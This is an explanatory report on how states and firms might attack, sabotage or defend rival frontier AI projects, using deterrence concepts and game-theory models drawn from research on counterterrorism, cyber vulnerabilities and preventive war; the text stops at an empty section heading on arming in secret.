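# Attacking and Defending Against a Rival's AI Development: Models and Evidence on Deterrence and Escalation

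## Threats, attacks and defences: the terms and the targets

A few companies and state-backed projects, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These frontier AI developers compete for customers, staff and computing power, and governments increasingly treat the competition as a matter of national security. Much of the strategic writing about it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide variety of tasks at least as well as people do. A state or firm that expects a rival to reach AGI first, or to pull far ahead before then, can accept the rival's lead, race to close it, defend its own project, attack the rival's, or threaten to attack. Most real strategies would combine these.

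A state may have reason to tolerate a rival's AI development. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller points out that China's leaders might prefer to be a "fast follower", letting American firms develop the technology first, obtaining the results through espionage, and counting on putting them to better use. Attacking those firms' projects would then damage what China was copying. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States rely almost entirely on defence, by making its AI sector resilient and preparing to counter hostile AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think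 tank, goes further. It urges American officials to run an exercise on when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. Another proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would base stability on the threat of sabotage.

The temptation to attack depends on how much leaders think a lead is worth. Mueller summarises AGI enthusiasts as expecting it to bring irresistible offensive power, invulnerable defences, explosive economic growth and the means to manipulate an enemy's politics. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the military claims are overblown, because a state with well-protected nuclear weapons would remain unconquerable even by a rival with AGI. CNAS adds that a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power,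 and might fail. But a leader who wrongly believes that a rival is about to become unbeatable has the same reason to attack as one who is right, which is why Mueller puts more weight on beliefs than on the technology itself.

### Preemption and prevention

A preemptive attack is one launched in the belief that the other side is about to attack. The attacker would rather not fight at all, but wants the advantage of moving first. Israel's air strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967 is the usual example, though historians still argue over whether Egypt was about to attack.

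A preventive attack aims at a rival that may pose little danger today but is growing stronger. The attacker expects to fight on worse terms if it waits, reasoning that Jack Levy sums up in *Preventive War* as "better now than later". Bismarck compared the idea to "suicide for fear of death". Levy's examples include Israel's strikes on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and on a Syrian facility in 2007.

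A strike on an AI project can fall between these two categories. Suppose a rival is a week away from deploying a system that its neighbours believe could disable their defences. No attack is imminent, so a strike on the project would be preventive by Levy's definition. But the neighbours have as little time to act as a state that sees bombers on the runway. It makes sense to call their strike preemptive too, and to reserve "preventive" for attacks on a rival whose threat is further off.

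Writers also disagree about how much violence the word "preventive" implies. Levy uses "preventive war" only for military force against an adverse shift in military power, and treats covert action as an alternative to it. Mueller deliberately defines "preventive attack" more broadly, to include cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination and coercive threats. Mueller's definition suits AI better because a state can damage a software project in many ways that are well short of war.

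Levy's conditions for prevention carry over more easily. The motive grows with the size, speed and permanence of the expected shift in power, and it is strongest when the rival is about to cross a threshold, such as acquiring its first nuclear weapon. It weakens when the declining state can find allies or build up its own strength in time. The case for a limited strike also depends on how much damage it would do, how the victim would respond and how long the victim would need to rebuild. If rebuilding would take a few years, Levy says, the benefit may be too brief to justify the risk. An AI developer might recover much faster, but an attacker who believes that a lead of a few months will settle the race may still think a delay of a few months is worth the risk.

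### Denial, punishment and escalation

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by changing what the would-be attacker expects to follow from it. Deterrence by denial means making the attack unlikely to succeed. For example, a developer might keep guarded copies of its most valuable files at several distant sites, so that destroying one site would achieve little. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to harm the attacker afterwards, as when a government announces that it will answer any attack on its data centres with sanctions or missiles.

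Mueller sorts a defender's measures along these lines, and counts active defences, concealment, hardening and spare capacity as denial. The defender pays for all of these in advance, whether or not an attack comes, and some of them slow the project they protect. Partial protection may achieve little, because the attacker can choose whatever weak point remains. An attacker who loses almost nothing by trying also has little reason to stop, even when the odds of success are very low, and some attacks on AI projects would be of this kind.

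Threatening punishment requires little of the defender until it has to carry out the threat, but the defender must know whom to punish. A cyberattack or covert sabotage may not reveal the attacker, as a missile strike does. The defender will also struggle to make a threat of heavy retaliation believable when the attack is small or deniable. Mueller adds positive inducements to the list, such as an agreement to share technology, which make leaving the rival alone more attractive than attacking it.

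Escalation is the use of more force, or a more serious kind of force, as each side responds to the other. For example, one state might cripple a rival's servers with a cyberattack, the rival might fire missiles at a data centre, and the first state might then bomb the launch site. Levy notes that a limited preventive strike can grow into all-out war if the target responds with force. He presumes that attackers consider this risk before they strike, so the risk of escalation is itself a partial deterrent.

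### Attack as a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The decision-makers are called players. Each outcome gives each player a payoff, a number that represents how good the outcome is for that player, counting everything the player cares about (money, security, risk). A player's best response is the choice that gives the highest payoff, given what the others do. In an equilibrium, every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

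Suppose two rivals, A and B, each have an AI project. Each must decide whether to hold back or sabotage the other's project, without knowing the other's decision. The payoffs below are invented, and each cell lists A's first and B's second.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A attacks | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by attacking. If B attacks, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by attacking. Whatever B does, A does better by attacking, and the same is true for B. In the only equilibrium, both attack and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. This game is the prisoner's dilemma, and the American research organisation RAND named its study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* after it.

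Suppose the payoff for attacking a restrained rival falls from 4 to 2. Better defences might cause this by making the attack less effective, and a reliable threat of retaliation might cause it by increasing the harm the attacker expects in return. Restraint is then the best response to restraint (3 against 2), while attack is still the best response to attack (1 against 0). The game now has two equilibria, one in which both sides hold back and one in which both attack, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. If A believes that B will attack with probability *p*, holding back gives A an average payoff of 3(1 − *p*), and attacking gives 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 2 − *p*. Attacking is better for A when *p* is greater than one half.

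In the revised game, neither side would attack a rival it trusted, but both may attack out of fear, which is the preemptive motive. In the original game, a side gains by attacking even a peaceful rival, which is closer to the preventive motive. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger of the AGI race lies in a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states know little about each other's capabilities and intentions. In the revised game, that ignorance would correspond to a poor estimate of *p*.

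Defence can also remove the equilibrium in which both sides attack, which punishment cannot do here. Suppose defence reduces the damage from an attack, so that a side that holds back while under attack gets 1.5 instead of 0, and the other payoffs stay the same. Holding back is then better than attacking whatever the rival does, so mutual attack is no longer an equilibrium. Defences cost money, however, and if both sides buy them, both get somewhat lower payoffs in every cell.

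Modelling a threat of retaliation requires a game with stages, because retaliation comes after the attack. Suppose B moves first. If B leaves A alone, each gets 3. If B attacks and A lets it pass, B gets 4 and A gets 1. If B attacks and A retaliates, B gets 1 and A gets 0, because retaliation uses up resources and repairs nothing. We solve the game by working backwards from its last stage. Once attacked, A prefers 1 to 0 and lets the attack pass. B can foresee this, so B attacks even if A has threatened to retaliate. Suppose instead that letting the attack pass would invite further attacks and leave A with −1. A would then retaliate, since 0 is better than −1, and B would leave A alone, since it would foresee getting 1 from attacking instead of 3.

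Many of the important choices are amounts, such as how much to spend on defence. Economists call two sides' spending levels strategic complements if more spending by one side makes the other want to spend more, and strategic substitutes if it makes the other want to spend less. As an example of complements, suppose A and B each respond best by spending 10 plus half of what the other spends. Both settle at 20. If a setback lowers A's best response to 7 plus half of B's spending, A drops to 16 and B to 18. With substitutes, the same setback makes B spend more. Suppose each side's best response is instead 30 minus half of what the other spends, so that both again settle at 20. If the setback lowers A's best response to 27 minus half of B's spending, A again drops to 16, but B rises to 22.

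When two developers are nearly level, their spending decisions are plausibly strategic complements, meaning that each spends more when the other does. A laggard that gives up once the leader is out of reach treats spending as a strategic substitute, spending less when the leader spends more. Whether hurting one side reduces or intensifies the competition depends on how each responds to the other's spending, and the two sides may respond differently.

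### What a frontier AI project consists of

An AI project has several kinds of target, which differ in how easily their owner can hide, move or replace them. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models national AI capability from its inputs: specialised chips (accelerators), electricity, cooling water, data sets and skilled workers. The model is a diagram of causes and effects, with no equations to solve. It measures a nation's AI power by its total computing capacity, which leaves out gains from better training methods. The model is useful here because it lists the possible targets and allows each of two rival nations to add to its own stock of every input and try to degrade the other's.

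Data centres are the most exposed target. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) gives estimates for two American sites. The Amazon and Anthropic site at New Carlisle, Indiana, holds the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws about 751 megawatts, approaching the output of a large nuclear reactor. The OpenAI and Oracle site at Abilene, Texas, draws about 295 megawatts. Nobody can hide or move such a building, and its owner cannot easily shift the work to an older facility, because the densest racks of AI chips need liquid cooling that older buildings lack. The power supply is just as fixed, and in parts of the United States a new grid connection takes years. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), reinforced construction and air defences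 are available but expensive, and may fail against sustained attacks by swarms of cheap drones. Iranian drones had already damaged Amazon facilities in the Gulf in March 2026.

Chips are an intermediate case. Once installed, they can be destroyed along with the building, but some standard chip models are small enough to smuggle, as Brookings notes, while others are much harder to steal. Their manufacture is a separate vulnerability, because so much of the most advanced production is in Taiwan. *Supply chain* (Brackett, 2026) stresses that every core component of an AI system depends on outside suppliers, so even a developer with perfectly secure premises may lose access to a component it needs.

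Model weights are the numbers that a system learns during training and that determine its behaviour. Like training data and software, they are stored as files, so a thief can copy them and leave the owner's version intact, and an attacker who destroys one copy gains nothing if another survives. This separates theft from sabotage more sharply than in most industries. Stealing weights can speed up the thief without slowing the victim, whereas wrecking a data centre slows the victim without giving the attacker anything. Keeping spare copies protects against destruction but makes theft harder to prevent, because each copy must be guarded.

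Skilled staff are scarce and can move. The Hoover Institution (2026) estimates that elite engineers and data scientists number in the hundreds, while the pool of electricians and other tradespeople who can build data centres is much larger but still limited. Clancy and Naugle treat the workforce as something a country can recruit from abroad or expand, though expanding it is slow and expensive. Mueller counts researchers and investors, as well as buildings and code, among the possible targets of a preventive attack.

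The inputs also depend on one another. A country with many accelerators still can't make progress if it lacks the electricity to run them, and each input takes a different time to expand. The harm from losing one therefore depends on which input is scarcest at the time and how long a replacement takes. Levy's question about rebuilding has a separate answer for each part of the project.

### Two meanings of "the adversary's investment"

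Strategists often ask whether some measure will reduce a rival's investment. The question is ambiguous because a rival invests in both attacks and AI development. Investment in attacks pays for cyber units, missiles, spies and anything else it could use against someone else's project, while investment in AI development pays for chips, data centres and researchers for its own.

A single measure can push a rival's investment in AI development and its investment in attacks in opposite directions. Suppose A hardens its data centres. B may spend less on attacks, since each one now achieves less, or more, to do the same damage as before. Either way, B has lost some of its ability to slow A down, and it may invest more in its own AI to keep up. Now suppose A sabotages B's data centres instead. This sets back B's development at once, but B may rebuild on a larger scale, and it has a new reason to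 pay for the means to retaliate. A claim that the sabotage "reduced B's investment" could therefore be true of development but false of attacks.

Levy observes that most case studies of preventive war concentrate on the state that strikes and neglect how the rising rival sees the danger and prepares for it. This leaves limited historical evidence about the rival's preparations, which we need to forecast its spending.

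The two budgets are also hard to separate in practice. A capable enough AI system is itself a tool for cyberattack, so spending on development can add offensive power even if the owner didn't intend it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contribute to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical, and that checking which is which would require intrusive access to a state's military and economic secrets. A government watching a rival build a large data centre can estimate its power draw fairly well, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether the data centre adds to the rival's development, its capacity to attack or both.

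## Models in which attack and defence are chosen together

Economists who study terrorism have built many models of governments that can both attack an enemy and protect themselves from it. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) condenses much of this work into a two-stage game. Countries 1 and 2 face the same terrorist group, which is based in country 2. In the first stage, each government chooses defensive measures, such as metal detectors and fortified embassies, and offensive measures, such as raids and arrests. In the second stage, the group observes these choices and divides its resources between attacks on country 1 and attacks on country 2. Writers on terrorism often call the offensive measures "proactive" or "preemptive", even when no attack is imminent.

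### The two-stage model

The damage the group does in a country is γ × *f*(*l*), where *l* is the resources the group devotes to that country and *f*(*l*) rises with *l*, with diminishing returns. The factor γ is the share of the damage that gets past the country's defences. It equals 1 when the country has no defences and shrinks as they grow, also with diminishing returns. The group's payoff is the damage in country 1 plus the damage in country 2, each multiplied by a weight, θ, that reflects how much the group wants to hurt that country. A government's loss is the damage in its own country plus the cost of its measures.

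The group's resources, *L*, shrink as the two governments' total offensive effort, *m*, grows. A raid by country 1 therefore also weakens the group's attacks on country 2.

We solve the game by working backwards. In the second stage, the group takes the governments' measures as given and moves resources between the two countries until the last unit is worth the same in each:

θ₁γ₁*f*′(*l*₁) = θ₂γ₂*f*′(*l*₂), with *l*₁ + *l*₂ = *L*(*m*)

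where *f*′ is the extra damage from one more unit. If country 1 improves its defences, γ₁ falls, and the last unit spent there brings the group less than it would in country 2. The group then moves resources to country 2 until the two sides are equal again. Offensive measures reduce the total that the group has to divide, so it spends less on both countries.

| What increases | Group's effort against country 1 | Group's effort against country 2 |
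|---|---|---|
| Country 1's defence | Falls | Rises |
| Country 2's defence | Rises | Falls |
| Either country's offence | Falls | Falls |

Suppose, for example, that the group has 100 units of resources, that it values damage to either country equally, and that *f*(*l*) is the square root of *l*. With no defences, it spends 50 units on each country and does about 7.1 units of damage in each. If country 1's defences block half of the damage there, the group spends 20 units on country 1 and 80 on country 2. Damage falls to about 2.2 in country 1 and rises to about 8.9 in country 2. If raids instead destroy half of the group's resources, it spends 25 units on each country and does 5 units of damage in each.

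In the first stage, each government foresees how the group will respond. When country 2 improves its defences, some attacks move to country 1, which then gains more from defending itself. Defences are therefore strategic complements, at least when the two countries are fairly similar. Offensive measures are strategic substitutes, because country 2's raids reduce the threat to country 1, so country 1 gains less from conducting its own. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler hold the other kind of measure fixed when deriving each result, so this version doesn't show how a government's raids would change its own spending on defence.

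The history of aircraft hijacking fits the prediction that defence diverts attacks. After airports in the United States and elsewhere installed metal detectors in January 1973, hijackings fell steeply, while other kinds of hostage-taking rose over the next three years. Stronger security at American embassies in the 1970s and 1980s similarly led to fewer attacks on embassy grounds and more on diplomats elsewhere. An AI developer that hardens its data centres might push attackers towards its chip suppliers, or towards a less careful developer.

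We can't use this model to predict how much an adversary will invest, because the group always spends everything it has, and offensive measures reduce that amount by assumption. To find out whether sabotage would reduce a rival's effort, we need a model in which the adversary chooses how much to spend.

### An adversary that chooses its total effort

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. An adversary chooses an amount of effort, *a*, and does damage equal to (1 − *d*)√*a*, where *d* is the share that the defender's measures block. Each unit of damage is worth *V* to the adversary. Each unit of effort costs *c*, and sabotage raises that cost to *c*(1 + *s*). The adversary therefore maximises

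*V*(1 − *d*)√*a* − *c*(1 + *s*)*a*.

An extra unit of effort brings in *V*(1 − *d*)/(2√*a*) and costs *c*(1 + *s*). The best level of effort makes these equal:

*a*\* = [*V*(1 − *d*)/(2*c*(1 + *s*))]².

The table shows the results when *c* is 1. Spending is effort multiplied by its cost per unit.

| Measures | *V* | Effort | Damage | Adversary's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
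| Defence alone (*d* = 0.5) | 8 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Sabotage alone (*s* = 1) | 8 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Both | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Sabotage that angers the adversary | 12 | 9 | 3 | 18 |
| Sabotage that angers it more | 16 | 16 | 4 | 32 |

Defence that blocks half of the damage reduces the adversary's effort from 16 to 4, and so does sabotage that doubles the adversary's costs. Using both reduces effort to 1. Defence alone leaves less damage than sabotage alone because it also reduces the damage from the attacks that still happen.

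The last two rows add backlash, meaning that the sabotage makes the adversary want to do more harm. If *V* rises from 8 to 12, effort is 9, still below its old level of 16. But each unit of effort now costs twice as much, so the adversary spends 18, more than before the sabotage. If *V* rises to 16, effort is back at 16 and spending has doubled. In general, effort exceeds its old level when *V* grows by a factor of more than 1 + *s*, and spending does so when *V* grows by a factor of more than √(1 + *s*). With *s* = 1, *V* has to double before effort rises above its old level, but an increase of about 41% is enough to raise spending. When the growth in *V* falls between these two thresholds, an intelligence agency that watched only the adversary's budget could conclude that the sabotage had backfired, even though the adversary's activity had fallen.

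There is some evidence for backlash. In April 1986, after a bombing at a Berlin discotheque killed and injured American service personnel, the United States bombed Muammar Qaddafi's compound in Libya, using planes flying from British bases. According to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, a statistical study by Enders and Sandler in 1993 found that terrorist attacks on American and British interests jumped in the next three months. Attacks returned to their earlier average in about a year.

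Bandyopadhyay and Sandler leave backlash out of their equations, but Jacobson and Kaplan model it. In their model, a government's strikes reduce attacks in the first period but help the terrorists recruit for the second. A government that looks ahead therefore strikes less, accepting more attacks now to face fewer later. Backlash from a state could last longer than the anger after the Libyan raid, because sabotage might lead a government to approve new data centres or a larger cyber force, which would remain after the anger had passed.

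### When pressure raises effort

In the example above, more defence always reduces the attacker's effort, but that result depends on the formula for damage. Zhuang and Bier's *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (2007) shows that an attacker's effort can first rise and then fall as defences improve. In one of its examples, an attack succeeds with probability *a*/(10(*a* + *d* + *c*)), where *a* is the attacker's effort, *d* is now the defender's spending and *c* is the target's built-in security. Success is worth *u* to the attacker, and each unit of effort costs 1. The attacker's optimal effort is √(*u*(*d* + *c*)/10) − (*d* + *c*), or zero if that is negative.

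Zhuang and Bier's graphs include a case where *c* is 1 and *u* is 500. If the defender spends nothing, their formula gives an attacker's effort of about 6.1 and a success rate of 8.6%. If the defender spends 11.5, the attacker's effort peaks at 12.5, and the success rate is 5%. A defender who expected effort to stay at 6.1 would have predicted about 3.3%. Defence still helps, but less than this defender expects, because the attacker responds by trying harder. The attacker gives up once the defender spends 49.

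Modest defences increase the attacker's effort only when the target is valuable enough. With *c* at 1, the target must be worth more than 40. The attacker ignores targets worth less than 10, and for those worth between 10 and 40, effort only falls as defences improve. A leading AI developer's model weights would probably be worth more than 40 to a rival state, so modest security could attract a more determined attack without stopping it.

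The defender also gains from letting the attacker see the defences. When *u* is 25, spending 1.5 is enough to deter the attacker completely if the attacker can observe it. If the spending is secret, complete deterrence can't be an equilibrium, because a defender who expected no attack would save the money, and the attacker, knowing this, would attack. Deterrence by denial therefore depends partly on publicity, although an AI developer that advertises its security would have to avoid revealing its weak points.

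Sabotage can lead a rival to invest more even without angering it. Suppose a rival needs 10 units of working computing capacity to train a new system, and expects sabotage to destroy 20% of whatever it builds. It must then build 12.5 units to have 10 left. If it expects to lose half, it must build 20. Investment rises with the expected damage until the project costs more than it is worth, and then drops to zero. If the finished system is worth as much to the rival as 15 units of capacity, this happens once the expected loss exceeds a third.

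Which of these rivals an AI developer resembles depends on its goal. A firm that sells AI services earns less from each extra chip than from the last, so it would buy fewer if costs rose. Leaving anger aside, sabotage would affect its development budget much as it affects the adversary's effort in the table. A developer that wants to finish a particular training run, match a competitor or reach AGI needs a certain amount of capacity and may gain little if it falls just short, so it is closer to the rival that replaces its losses. The replacement example probably fits government-backed projects best, since a state can keep paying after private investors would have stopped.

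In a race where sabotage is tempting, then, it is safer to assume that limited sabotage will raise spending on AI development. It may still slow the rival's project, because replacements take time and the rival may be unable to get more chips or electricity at any price.

### Several countries with one enemy

Arce and Sandler (2005), in *Counterterrorism*, argue that governments that fear the same enemy tend to defend too much and attack too little. A raid helps every country that the enemy threatens, but only the country that carries it out pays for it, so each would prefer another to attack. Guards mainly help the country that hires them, and may divert attacks to its neighbours.

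As a hypothetical example, suppose a raid uses 6 units of the raider's resources and benefits the raider and one other country by 4 units each. The total benefit of 8 exceeds the 6 used, but the raider alone would lose 2, so neither country raids. If both raided, each would gain 2. Now suppose defence uses 4 units of a country's resources, prevents 6 units of damage at home and diverts 4 units of damage to the neighbour. Each country gains 2 by defending, whatever the neighbour does, but when both defend, each is 2 worse off than if neither had.

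The outcome can change if the enemy concentrates its attacks on one country. If a raid is worth 7 to the main target, that country will raid alone, and the other will benefit without raiding. Arce and Sandler find that a government that suffers a disproportionate share of the attacks may stop relying on defence altogether. *Terrorism Deterrence in a Two Country Framework* (2013) extends the pattern to research and development. One country's defence leads the other to defend more, while its offensive measures or research let the other do less.

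In *The Interplay Between Preemptive and Defensive Counterterrorism Measures*, Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2009) combine attack and defence in one game to work out which country becomes the attacker. The two governments first choose how much to attack the terrorist group, and these attacks reduce the total threat, *T*. They then choose their defences, *a*₁ and *a*₂, which affect only where the group strikes. It strikes country 1 with probability *a*₂/(*a*₁ + *a*₂), so a country becomes safer by strengthening its defences relative to its neighbour's.

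In the second stage, each government adds defence until an extra unit costs as much as it saves. If a unit costs *c*₁ in country 1 and *c*₂ in country 2, the group strikes country 1 with probability *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). For example, if a unit costs 3 in country 1, which has long borders, and 1 in country 2, the group strikes country 1 with probability 3/4. Country 1 then loses 15/16 of *T* in damage and defence spending combined, and country 2 loses 7/16.

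Country 1 therefore gains about twice as much as country 2 from any reduction in the threat. If the cost of each unit of attack is constant, country 1 does all the attacking, even if each unit costs it up to about twice as much as it would cost country 2. Because the attacks reduce the threat, both governments spend less on defence. A country is more likely to be the attacker if it has more citizens and property abroad, or if it is the group's preferred target. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler think all of this describes the United States after 2001.

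They also discuss a case that the model fits less well. Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, threatens both Pakistan and India. India is the main target and is expensive to defend, so it should have been the attacker, but when Bandyopadhyay and Sandler wrote, it had not attacked the group inside Pakistan. Their explanation is that doing so might have started a nuclear war, which made the cost of attacking extremely high, perhaps infinite. (India has bombed militant sites in Pakistan since then, so the cost was evidently not infinite.)

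Sabotage of a leading AI project would create a similar temptation to free ride. A state that slowed the leader would help every other state and firm that feared the leader, but would face retaliation alone. A state that stole the leader's model weights could keep them to itself, so each rival has a reason to prefer espionage and leave sabotage to others.

### Keeping software flaws or fixing them

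The terrorist groups in these models have no projects of their own for governments to sabotage. Moore, Friedman and Procaccia (2010), in *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?*, study two states that can both attack and be attacked. A state that discovers a software flaw can keep it secret for a future cyberattack or tell the manufacturer, who fixes it. Moore and colleagues assume that both states run the same software, so disclosing a flaw also protects the rival, and neither state can then use the flaw as a weapon.

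One state finds the flaw first and chooses whether to disclose it or keep it secret. If it keeps the flaw secret, the other may find it independently and must make the same choice. Neither knows whether it was the first. If only one state ends up knowing about the flaw, it gets 1 − δ and the other gets −1 − δ, where δ is the harm that criminals do to each society while the flaw remains open. If both know about it, their advantages cancel out and each gets −δ. If either discloses it, both get 0.

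Suppose that the two states are equally skilled and that δ is 0.2. Averaging over who finds the flaw gives these payoffs, with A's first:

| | B keeps flaws | B discloses flaws |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps flaws | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.2, −0.3 |
| A discloses flaws | −0.3, 0.2 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both states keep their flaws. Once δ is greater than one third, one of the two discloses, and when the states differ in skill it tends to be the weaker one. At a δ of 0.5, for example, a state whose rival keeps its flaws gets −0.5 from keeping its own and about −0.38 from disclosing them. Mutual disclosure is an equilibrium only when δ is 1, which means an exclusive flaw is worth nothing to the state that holds it.

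Mutual disclosure fails because a state that knows its rival always discloses can safely keep the flaws it finds secret. If state A finds an unpatched flaw, it can infer that state B has not found it yet. At worst, B finds the flaw later and has it fixed, which gives A the same payoff as disclosing it.

Moore and colleagues' second game also lets states attack using the flaw. If both states hold it, the first to attack gains 1 and the other loses 1. Mutual disclosure is never an equilibrium. A state that would probably strike first always prepares to attack, even when its rival is much more skilled. Two evenly matched states both prepare to attack.

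These results depend on how often two states find the same flaw. Moore and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft software in which about 8% of flaws were found and reported again before they became public. At a rate this low, a state that keeps a flaw secret will probably remain the only one that knows about it, so both states have a strong reason not to disclose. In a companion paper, *Cyber-sword v. cyber-shield*, Friedman, Moore and Procaccia consider a national monitoring system that could detect a rival testing its secret flaws. If this doubled the United States' chance of discovering those flaws, the rival would disclose flaws more often, because its secrets would be worth less. The effect might be similar if both states used AI systems to search the same software and those systems tended to find the same flaws.

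### From terrorists to rivals that can respond in kind

Some of these results assume very little about the adversary, so they should hold for AI developers and the states behind them. Defence will divert any attacker that can choose its targets. Whenever several parties fear the same project, each can free ride on another's sabotage.

The claim that offensive measures weaken the enemy is harder to apply to rival states. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler assume that raids shrink a terrorist group's resources, and a government usually loses only what it spends on a raid. A state with a large economy can replace what it loses and can sabotage the attacker's projects in return. India's restraint towards Pakistan shows how much the prospect of retaliation can matter, but Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's model can represent it only as a higher price for attacking. Moore and colleagues give both sides the same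 weapons, but their games leave out retaliation, escalation and the problem of attribution, and every attack succeeds.

The order of moves also differs. In Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's model, the governments commit first and the terrorists respond. This makes it a Stackelberg game, a form that researchers have also used for AI security. Two rival AI projects may instead choose their attacks and defences at about the same time and largely in secret.

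The most important difference for AI is that a terrorist group spends its resources only on attacks, while a rival developer also has a project to build. The two-stage model can be adapted to include this choice. Suppose a rival has 20 units to divide between AI development and attacks, each with the same square-root returns as before. If it values them equally, it spends 10 on each. Sabotage that makes development half as productive leads it to spend 4 on development and 16 on attacks. Even if the sabotage also destroys a quarter of its budget, it spends 12 on attacks, still more than the original 10. If there is no sabotage but better defences make its attacks half as productive, it spends 16 on development and 4 on attacks.

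A rival that needs a fixed capacity responds to sabotage differently. If it must have 10 working units and expects to lose 20% of what it builds, it spends 12.5 of its 20 units on development and has 7.5 left for attacks. The same sabotage can therefore make one rival more aggressive and leave another with fewer resources for attacks. Neither calculation includes growth in the rival's strength over time. Such growth is the usual motive for a preventive attack and the starting point for Peter Schram's work on hassling, the use of low-level attacks to slow a rising rival.

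## Models of a rising rival that can be slowed or attacked

A rival that is weak today may be able to demand much more in a few years. Political scientists study this problem with bargaining models, in which two states divide something they both want, such as territory or influence, and either can go to war instead of accepting its share. They call the state growing stronger the rising state, or riser, and the other the declining state, even if only by comparison. In a race to AGI, the riser is whichever side expects to gain from the next breakthrough, and it may already be the leader.

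### The commitment problem

War is destructive, so some peaceful division would always leave both sides better off than fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why states may fight anyway, even when each knows exactly how strong the other is and what the other wants.

In Fearon's model, state A is rising and state B is declining. In each period, they divide a benefit worth 1. A demands a share, and B either accepts what is left or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole benefit from then on. A would win a war in the first period with probability *p*₁ and a war in any later period with a higher probability, *p*₂. War reduces B's payoff by *c*. A unit of benefit received one period later is worth δ today, where δ is less than 1.

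From the second period on, A demands as much as B will give up without a fight. B foresees this, and the most A can offer in the meantime is the entire benefit of the first period. B attacks at once if even that is too little, which happens when

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)².

B attacks if it expects to lose a lot of military power compared with the harm a war would do to it. The commitment problem is that A is willing to promise to keep its later demands modest, but nobody can hold A to that promise once it is stronger.

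Suppose δ is 0.9, so the whole stream of benefits is worth 10 today. A's chance of winning is about to rise from 40% to 70%, and war costs each side 2. If B attacks now, it expects 60% of 10, minus 2, which is 4. If it waits, A will leave it only 0.1 in each later period, so B gets at most 1.9 in total. B therefore attacks, and A expects 2, whereas a permanent even split would have given each side 5.

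The speed of the rise matters as well as its size. Suppose A's chance of winning rises by the same 30 points, but in six steps of five points each. A can now keep B from attacking by giving it 85% of the benefit in the first period and a little less in each later period, even though B ends up with the same 0.1 per period.

B attacks because, as Fearon puts it, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept", not because it expects A to attack later. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army for this reason, since a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and could not credibly promise not to. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but he doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself.

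*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the argument to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The essay estimates a more than 50% chance that a country developing superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival. Other countries could not then punish that country for breaking its earlier promises. The estimate is a personal one with no calculation behind it, but the argument about promises holds for any leader that others can no longer punish.

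### Breakthroughs that may never come

In Fearon's model, states know when power will shift. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, make the timing random. In each period, each state has some probability of acquiring a new weapon, and the balance of power depends on whether neither, one or both have it. Bas and Coe find that war is more likely when the expected shift is large, probable and lasting.

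Suppose, in the example above, that A's jump from 40% to 70% might not come in the next period. B attacks if the probability that it will is above about 22%. At 15%, B waits, and about one time in seven the jump comes in the next period. At 30%, B attacks, even though the jump probably would not have come that soon. States can therefore attack when no shift was imminent, or fail to attack just before a large one. Bas and Coe think the United States made the second mistake after 1945, when it did nothing to stop the Soviet nuclear programme, partly because it expected the Soviets to need much longer than they did.

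A shift in power is durable if the other side can't soon acquire the same weapon. Bas and Coe assume that a state is at least as likely to acquire a weapon after its rival does as before, because it then knows that the weapon works and may be able to steal the design. Rivals have less reason to attack an AI developer if they can copy its advances within months, and more reason if its AI system would help it keep extending its lead.

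War can also break out before either side has the weapon. This is more likely if one side has a better chance of getting it first, or if both expect a war as soon as one side gets it. In the second case, a state may prefer to fight now, on more even terms. This pre-weapon stage is probably the closest match to the period before AGI, when each side can guess who is ahead.

Fearon suggests that a rising state could avoid an attack by handing over some of the sources of its new strength. Bas and Coe are sceptical because a transfer before the breakthrough would leave the expected shift in power in place, and the declining state would soon want another. They also think the rising state is unlikely to make a transfer after the breakthrough, when the declining state can no longer credibly threaten war to obtain it.

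### Arming in secret

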